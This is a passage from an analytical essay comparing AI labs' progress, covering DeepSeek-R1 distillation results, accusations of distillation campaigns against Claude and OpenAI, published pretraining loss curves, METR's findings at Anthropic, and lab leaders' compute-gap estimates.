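DeepSeek ran a related experiment with its own model as the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples. Most of the examples were solutions generated by an intermediate version of R1, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on these six models.

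The table shows the four students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, along with their teacher and GPT-4o. It also includes a model that DeepSeek trained from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning but without a teacher. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science.

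| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion active | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
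| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The largest student beat the model without a teacher on all three tests, by 26 points on AIME, even though the model without a teacher was trained on more than 5 million of its own attempts. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is cheaper and better for small models, but that advancing beyond current limits may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

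DeepSeek did most of the computation behind the student's post-training. Training the largest student on the 4.3 billion tokens of examples, three times over, took about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of its pretraining compute. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to create the examples and 147,000 for all of R1's post-training. If DeepSeek's chips ran as fast as they did in pretraining, including the 5,000 hours would more than triple the student's post-training compute, and including all 147,000 would multiply it by about 70.

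Epoch AI used the scores to estimate that distillation had reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Keeping a similar share of R1's score also took a much larger student on GPQA (32 billion parameters for 87%) than on MATH (1.5 billion for 86%).

Much of the difference probably comes from the mix of training examples, which included 395,285 on mathematics and only 10,124 on science and related subjects. The two smallest students also started from Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had already specialized in mathematics, so R1 accounts for only part of their MATH scores. And because the best models score near the maximum on MATH, weaker ones look closer to them than they are. The 7-billion-parameter student scored only 4.5 points below R1 but got 2.7 times as many problems wrong. GPQA probably also depends more on scientific knowledge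 than MATH does, and a model acquires that knowledge mostly in pretraining and needs parameters to store it.

### Why the saving may stop short of tenfold

Because the saving depends heavily on the test, Epoch AI looked for distilled models that had kept a broad range of abilities. It considered Olmo 3, where the saving in training data was at most sixfold, and OpenAI's "mini" models, which save parameters instead. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the small model does considerably worse on some benchmarks. Neither the saving in data nor the saving in parameters converts easily into compute.

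Epoch AI expects distillation to narrow a tenfold compute gap several-fold but not close it, for four reasons. Small models can't hold all the knowledge in a large one, and distilled models may do well on a few benchmarks but worse in general. Leading labs can also keep their best models private or choose who uses them. And a follower that wants a strong reasoning model still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

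*DeepSeek-R1* describes training the students by ordinary fine-tuning on text, which a rival could also do. Epoch AI thought they had learned from R1's full probabilities, so the results are more relevant to rivals than it assumed. But the results may overstate what a rival could gain from distillation, because DeepSeek had all of R1's reasoning to train on, whereas OpenAI and Google hide their models' reasoning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers without the reasoning behind them would be very hard to train on. A rival therefore has to find a way to extract the reasoning.

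### Anthropic's accusation

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of training their models on Claude's outputs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China.

| Lab | Exchanges alleged | What the prompts sought | Evidence cited for the link |
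|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics | Shared payment methods, synchronized traffic, metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fit its public product plans |

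Anthropic also cited IP addresses and said other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the underlying records. If accurate, the description is good evidence of who was querying Claude and why, but it doesn't show how much the answers improved anyone's model. Anthropic nevertheless said that the labs' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on American models, and that people were wrong to take those advances as proof that innovation can get around export controls. Anthropic competes with these labs and supports the controls, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

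### How much the answers could have helped

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in response to the accusation, Lambert estimated how much data the campaigns produced. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns would have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them for MiniMax. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion tokens. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he didn't consider it a crucial factor in the labs' abilities.

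Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect. By his own assumptions they would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, not far short of the 4.3 billion that greatly improved the Qwen2.5 students. But DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model and so had less to learn, and it used some of its prompts only to have Claude grade answers. So a token count can't be converted into a compute multiplier. Lambert adds that answers from a stronger teacher sometimes make a student worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem. A lab that solves it has an advantage in method, even though the data came from someone else.

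Reinforcement learning limits what a teacher model can contribute, because the model being trained has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and a rival's answers can't replace them. In his later essay, Lambert describes distillation as a way to start fine-tuning, especially in an unfamiliar field, before a lab spends a long time filtering data and doing reinforcement learning. He expects distillation to matter less as labs do more reinforcement learning.

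Millidge similarly argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that data from frontier models is a fantastic start for reasoning but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. He doubts that losing it would hold Chinese labs back much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the loss would set labs back only temporarily, and would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with their own data.

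The Chinese company ByteDance may serve as a rough comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro is inefficient for its size, as one would expect if distillation explains some of the other labs' efficiency. But this is a single company, and a lab with plenty of compute has less need to be efficient anyway.

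### Later accusations and replies

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts since April, almost twice the February total for three labs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

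In July, US officials claimed that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from American models. Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement".

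The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, not from measurements of what any model gained. Some details are also hard to reconcile with the dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after both, so the claim can apply only to later versions. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to have affected K3.

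The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The first row of the invented example has the same problem, because the follower pays nothing for the teacher. How much this matters for V3 depends on how much distilled data went into the original model, which the agencies don't say.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations the next day, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. A spokesperson called them groundless, said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

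On September 30, OpenAI said it had disrupted a distillation campaign against its reasoning models. It blamed Moonshot, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). The campaign used a new way around OpenAI's encryption. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI tied parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link. By late October, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs. Neither Anthropic's figures nor the government's measure how large a role distillation plays in China's AI sector, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

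### Looking for the teacher in the student

Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own traffic for suspicious accounts. Outsiders have only the finished model, so they look in its writing for signs that it was trained on another model's output. One method, known as slop forensics, finds the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often, then uses the similarities to arrange the models in something like an evolutionary tree.

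According to Epoch AI, the results could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to those of Google's Gemini. But Epoch AI gives no accuracy figure for the method and is unsure how much weight to give it. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's data. The R1 students would be a useful test of the method because their teacher is known. Even a reliable match would only identify the teacher, without measuring how much the student had gained.

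Another clue is that some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's reasoning, since a model trained to predict text learns to reproduce phrases that occur regularly in that text.

Similar phrasing can also have an innocent cause, because text written by AI models is now common on the web. *DeepSeek-R1* states that V3's pretraining data contained only ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data. But DeepSeek noticed that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. If this account is right, V3's advantage over Llama 3.1 405B as a base model owes little to deliberate distillation. Every lab that collects web pages gets some AI-written text, and labs that collect them later probably get more.

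DeepSeek also tested whether a model can learn to reason without examples of another model's reasoning. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, while Alibaba's own fine-tuned version scored 7.9%. So reinforcement learning can teach a model some reasoning without those examples. But R1 scored 79.8%, and this experiment can't separate the effect of V3's larger size from that of the OpenAI answers in its training data.

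American labs learn from Chinese models as well. Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently but began the fine-tuning with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot's open release made this legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs this way. If Kimi K2.5 had itself learned from Claude, some of Inkling's ability would come from Anthropic's compute, which would not be included in the training compute of either Moonshot or Thinking Machines.

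## What the labs' own loss curves show

When a lab trains on answers copied from a rival's model, it mostly does so after pretraining, which is also when reinforcement learning happens. Benchmark scores reflect both pretraining and this later training, so they can't show which one put a lab ahead. Pretraining loss measures only the results of pretraining. Labs rarely publish it, but OpenAI and Anthropic each released a history of their pretraining losses in late 2026, twelve days apart.

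### Thirteen OpenAI models

On November 22, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the base models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Pachocki proposed that developers use this measure to compare their models and agree on safety standards.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests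 an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures").

Nine months at the faster rate would lower the loss by 0.12. Because loss is a logarithm, that drop would raise the probability a model typically gives to the right token by about 12%. At the slower rate, the same improvement would take more than five years.

### Two years of research at once

Something other than faster research could also explain the break. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI stalled on pretraining and then caught up. gw says it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in the curve.

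gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest public model on the chart. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research, and use its spare chips for a few larger runs that may have overlapped. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out.

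A stall followed by a catch-up exaggerates the break by flattening the first line and steepening the second. Averaged over the two stalled years and the nine months after them, loss on METR's lines falls by about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate. A lab that had improved steadily by about 0.06 a year would have reached the same loss without any break. If gw is right, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up its backlog, but it should stay steep if OpenAI's research has become permanently faster.

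The stall is also hard to attribute to compute, algorithms or data. According to gw, OpenAI had spare chips and two years of unused research but lacked a large training run that worked. A rival could have overtaken OpenAI's base models during those years with the same chips and ideas.

### Could the test have caused the break?

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

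One reason for suspicion is that the test text is code. If recent models trained on more code than older ones, their loss on code could fall quickly even if they were improving slowly at predicting other text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) lists the amount of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture. The three losses correlated strongly, so a model that predicted code well usually predicted other text well too. This makes the objection less likely to hold in general, but it can't rule out that OpenAI in particular added a lot of code to its training data in early 2026.

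A change of tokenizer could also distort the curve. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer fits 5% more code into each token, an equally good model would have a loss about 5% higher, such as 0.84 instead of 0.80. That difference is about half the total improvement between 2022 and early 2026, so the flat part of the curve may hide some real progress. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so this switch can't have caused a break in 2026.

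According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also admits that the amount of test text is small. This matters more for the curve's height than its shape, because every model predicted the same text and an unusually easy or hard sample would affect them all.

### Better models with the same loss

Comparing a single lab's losses with its benchmark scores roughly separates the effect of pretraining from the effect of everything after it. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

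That progress is easier to judge on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, where GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. At their average slope, this gap matches the gain expected from about 500 times as much training compute. With the slopes of individual Llama families, the estimate ranges from 190 to 6,300 times. If GPT-5's base model was about as good as GPT-4's, nearly all of the gain came from post-training and from letting the model reason for longer before it answers.

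GPT-4.5 was the exception to the flat stretch. It was a larger model, and its loss is close to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released much later. GPT-4.5 therefore had a better base model than GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 was the OpenAI model near the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at the end of 2025, so a lab with a better base model can still have a weaker product.

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on December 4, in response to Pachocki. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability on measures such as the ECI but hardly changed the loss. He still considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining.

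Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, rose from 130 to 140 over about eight months. That is a rate of 15 points a year, with almost none of the gain coming from better pretraining. Anthropic's models as a whole improved at about the same rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Three models are too few to show that pretraining contributed nothing over that whole period, and METR finds that the loss of Anthropic's models kept falling before 2026.

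OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026, unlike Anthropic's. METR thinks this may partly explain why Anthropic's curve has a less obvious break. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is harder to see. So OpenAI probably relied more heavily than Anthropic on post-training to reach similar scores in 2025.

To estimate how much progress happens outside pretraining, Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model. The data covered 19 open-weight models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The equation explained 90% of the variation in their scores. Among models with the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0).

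The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, and about half of that progress (6.9 points, or 52%) did not show up in the loss. The same equation could in principle divide a gap between two open-weight models into a part that their base models explain and a remainder. But 19 models are too few for much confidence about any one lab, and Ivanov found that the results could shift more when the sample included only one lab's models. Ivanov is also unsure whether the 52% applies to closed models.

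### A fall in loss without a jump in scores

OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining should have made its models' scores rise faster in 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index, the MCI, shows a break in trend at that time.

Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested a reason in a December 5 research note, described by Techkoll. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem, and improving this ability can raise benchmark scores even if the base model barely improves. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between this ability and pretraining, and both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly. Better use of output could therefore have raised scores while pretraining stalled, and later gains could have come from better pretraining without changing the overall pace.

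METR describes such notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, and the explanation is only a hypothesis. Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some indirect support. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. A separate straight line for reasoning models fit those three best, with a one-time jump and a slope two to three times as steep as for other models. The exception was WeirdML V2, where scores rose at a constant rate. That test restricts models the most of the four, allowing only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs haven't focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of task, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

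If the METR researchers are right, two labs with the same ECI score could have base models of very different quality. Testing both labs' models under the same tight output limit would help reveal such a difference, because a lab that relied on long reasoning to make up for weak pretraining would lose more points than its rival.

### Why the two curves can't share an axis

OpenAI and Anthropic measured their models on different text, and some text is much easier to predict. A model's loss of 0.7 on one lab's code cannot be used to infer its loss on the other lab's test.

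They also use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Shorter tokens are easier to guess, since each one contains less of the text, so the loss per token comes out lower even if the model is no better. A comparison per byte removes this advantage. (A byte is a unit of stored text, usually one character in English.)

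Suppose two labs run their base models on the same file of 12,000 bytes. The losses and token lengths here are invented.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4 | 3 |
| Tokens in the file | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Loss per token | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Loss over the whole file | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| Loss per byte | 0.175 | 0.200 |

Lab A's model is the better predictor because it gives the whole file a higher probability, which means its total loss is lower. Lab B has the lower loss per token because its total loss is divided by more tokens.

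The difference between loss per token and loss per byte would matter for any limit applied to all labs. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. With Lab A's tokenizer, 0.70 per token is 0.175 per byte. Lab B's model would have to reach 0.525 per token to be equally good, so a limit of 0.70 per token would stop Lab B much earlier. Several OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers isn't hard.

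Converting loss per token to loss per byte is simple if labs publish how many bytes their tokens contain on the test text, but it doesn't correct for labs testing on different texts. The ratio of a lab's slopes before and after a break is a little safer to compare than levels, because changing the units rescales both slopes by the same factor. METR's figure of 7.1 would be the same in bytes, as long as OpenAI's tokenizer didn't change in between, but it could still differ on other text.

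A proper shared test would measure every lab's models on the same text, written after the models' training data ended, and report loss per byte. Ivanov's test of open-weight models did this. OpenAI's codebase would be a poor choice, because OpenAI's models may have trained on similar code by the same programmers. Several kinds of text would be better than one, since Ivanov found that results on individual datasets didn't always agree closely.

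Labs would also have to agree on where pretraining ends. Ai2 used a special data mix near the end of pretraining for its OLMo 2 models. If one lab included worked solutions in that stage and another saved them for post-training, their base models would differ even if both labs used the same total data.

Closed labs are unlikely to hand over their base models, so they would have to run the test themselves or let an outside evaluator run it on the labs' computers. The results would be harder to trust if a safety limit depended on them. Ivanov notes that a model could have infinite perplexity because it never outputs the letter Z, yet still be arbitrarily capable. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman suggests that a lab could easily raise its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about.

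### From loss to compute

Even a perfect shared test would show only which lab had the better base model. To explain the difference, an analyst would first have to convert the gap in loss into effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their small Transformers with a curve that has this form:

L − E = A × C^(−α)

Here L is loss, C is training compute and E is the loss of a perfect model. If a lab's loss falls from L₁ to L₂, its effective compute rises by a factor of

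((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

Suppose the loss falls from 0.85 to 0.73, about as much as it would fall in nine months at OpenAI's new rate. The starting point is invented, and α is 0.093, the value for the small Transformers. The answer depends heavily on E.

| Loss of a perfect model (E) | Rise in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5× |
| 0.5 | 90× |
| 0.6 | 1,100× |

Code contains many details that no model could predict, such as arbitrary names, so E is above zero. Outsiders don't know E for OpenAI's test, or the right α for models of this size. OpenAI can estimate both by training a series of models with the same recipe.

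Even an outsider who knew that the answer was 90 would need to know the training compute. If OpenAI's newest model used 10 times as much compute as the one before the break, its recipe improved by a factor of 9. If it used 30 times as much, the recipe improved by a factor of 3, and if it used 90 times as much, the recipe didn't improve at all. The loss curve is the same in all three cases. gw's account involves both larger runs and accumulated research, and the chart doesn't show how much each contributed.

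This is why Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If that plot showed several model sizes for each recipe, readers could measure the compute multiplier between recipes, though the multiplier would still combine the effects of algorithms and data. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't provide the figures needed for such a plot, since it gives only an upper limit.

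### One speed-up each

Benchmark scores also have breaks in trend, which came at different times in different labs. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

nostalgebraist concludes that the 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's. It carried OpenAI past the other labs, so for a while its trend and the industry's were nearly the same. Anthropic's scores had been rising slightly faster than OpenAI's before either break, and after they too doubled their pace in late 2025, they were again rising faster.

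OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once. If Anthropic's speed-up had come on top of OpenAI's, the frontier would now be moving at four times its original pace. Because the two didn't compound, nostalgebraist asks whether they had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, OpenAI led in 2024 and 2025 because it was first to use the technique at scale, and it lost that lead when Anthropic did the same.

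The loss curves support the first half of this argument. OpenAI's scores accelerated while its base models barely improved, so something after pretraining must have caused the acceleration. Anthropic's case is less clear. If reinforcement learning alone explained its acceleration, its loss curve should not have changed. METR's impression is that the loss fell somewhat faster in 2026, which suggests that better pretraining also contributed, at least after the first few months.

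Anthropic reportedly reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models within about two weeks, so the long delay probably wasn't due to not knowing the idea. This doesn't refute nostalgebraist, because a lab can copy a method quickly and still take much longer to build enough practice tasks and make large runs work.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR has seen more of the relevant evidence than any other outsider who has written about it publicly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. According to METR's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), their data included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning and the training compute used for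 each. With the same data from a rival, an analyst could explain much of the gap between the two labs.

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had in the previous year and a half. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included all developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models. The first would mean that Anthropic had been closer to the leaders than it seemed, and the second that its scores still understate its models' capabilities relative to rivals'.

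The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest model family, with no lasting change in pace. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph with both a jump and a change of slope. This fit the scores quite well, with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to start affecting research raised the ratio to 1.69.

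A jump and a change of slope suggest different causes. A larger model could produce a jump through compute alone, while a steeper slope requires either compute to grow or the recipe to improve faster than before. dprkay quotes METR as confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause, which leaves the recipe. dprkay adds that individual models could still have been above or below the usual trend in compute. For example, one possible reason Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.7 is that Anthropic used unusually little compute for Opus 4.7.

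If growth in compute stayed the same, gains from the recipe must have sped up by more than the total did. The AECI trend nearly doubled, from about 15 points a year to about 29. If growing compute supplied 6 points a year in both periods, the recipe's contribution would have risen from about 9 points a year to about 23, a factor of about 2.6.

METR's finding is about the compute used to train models, but experiments take compute too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats hiring and experiment compute as inputs that might also have sped up. So Anthropic's recipe could still have improved faster because its researchers had more chips. METR guesses that AI systems caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It also thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Davidson notes that the details were redacted, so outsiders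 can't tell whether those factors included the reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist suspects.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers know this because METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which suggests that it believes it knows something useful that its rivals don't. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the full report contained Anthropic's loss figures. Anthropic published its loss curve a month after the report came out.

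The rest of the evidence might not settle the matter even if Anthropic published it. METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

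## Explanations given by the labs' own people

In public, lab leaders usually sound more certain about the causes of a gap than METR's researchers did about Anthropic's progress. They know how their own teams train models but much less about their rivals' training runs. Many are also trying to raise money, recruit researchers or influence chip policy. Still, a few have named a cause for a gap and put a number on it, which lets outsiders check the claim.

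### A factor of two for methods and a factor of two for data

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated the gap in a July 2024 interview with a Chinese business outlet, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said the best Chinese labs might need twice as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their model designs and training methods were weaker. They might have to double that again, to four times as much, because they learned less from their data.

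Both numbers are compute multipliers, so on a log scale algorithms and data each account for half of the difference in recipes. The estimate leaves out any difference in the size of the training runs. If a Chinese lab also had only a tenth of its rival's compute, it would be 40 times behind in effective compute.

Liang didn't explain how DeepSeek got these figures, and those for closed foreign labs must have been partly guesswork. But he had little to gain from calling Chinese methods inferior. DeepSeek wasn't raising money, and he said its problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. The admission may have helped with recruiting, since he was presenting DeepSeek as a place for original research in an industry that mostly copied.

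The estimate is for mid-2024. Five months later, DeepSeek released V3, which beat Llama 3.1 405B on most tests with less than a tenth of the training compute. This doesn't contradict Liang, because he had already said that Llama's design was two generations behind the frontier in efficiency.

### Was DeepSeek-V3 on trend?

In January 2025, after DeepSeek's low costs had alarmed investors, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's V3 model was in line with the industry's usual progress. He wrote that every leading lab regularly finds compute multipliers, most of them small (about 1.2x), some around 2x and a very few around 10x. He guessed that together they cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year.

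He argued that because American labs had developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o about a year earlier, a model as good as these should by then have cost three to four times less. V3 was weaker, and he generously put the gap at a factor of 2 on the scaling curve. A cost about 8 times lower would therefore be normal, and he judged V3 "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

Amodei said Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3's published cost of $5.6 million was between 3.6 and 8.9 times lower. The expected factor was 8, so DeepSeek was between 2.2 times less efficient than the trend and 1.1 times more efficient. If American labs were on the trend themselves, DeepSeek had closed much of the fourfold gap that Liang described, even by a competitor's reckoning.

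The conclusion that V3 did not beat the trend depends on the guess that algorithmic progress is fourfold a year. Amodei mentions a 2020 paper by his team that put it at 1.68-fold a year. At that rate, the expected saving would be only 3.4-fold, and V3 would have beaten the trend by a factor of up to 2.7.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that Amodei's estimate of fourfold a year is too high. Over seven years it would compound to 16,000-fold, whereas the essay puts improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, at less than tenfold. Its author suspects double-counting. Suppose a lab buys more chips, its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold gain, but an outsider who assumed 60% all along has already counted it as compute. The essay's author has never trained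 a language model and says it feels odd to correct Amodei. Ho and colleagues later estimated about sixfold a year, though their figure includes better data and post-training.

Amodei wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips. If a Chinese lab had made an extraordinary breakthrough with few chips, the controls would look pointless, so it suited him to find the result ordinary. Calling it ordinary also made a competitor look less impressive. To his credit, he accepted DeepSeek's cost figure, praised its engineering and took no position on distillation, though Anthropic accused DeepSeek of it a year later.

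He also thought DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American labs, because it reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, within a factor of 2 or 3 of what the major American companies had. But minutes of a 2026 investor meeting put DeepSeek's computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 such chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. If the minutes are right, either the earlier report was wrong or DeepSeek no longer had most of those chips. Some of the 50,000 may have belonged to its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer.

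Amodei also expected the gap in chips to grow greatly, and in 2026 Chinese labs said that it had become large. His prediction about reasoning models has been less accurate. He attributed R1's success to reinforcement learning for reasoning being so new that spending even $1 million on it brought huge gains. He thought several companies could therefore make good reasoning models for a while, but that this would "rapidly cease to be true". By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was closer to the leading closed models at its release than R1 had been a year and a half earlier.

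### Liang's second explanation

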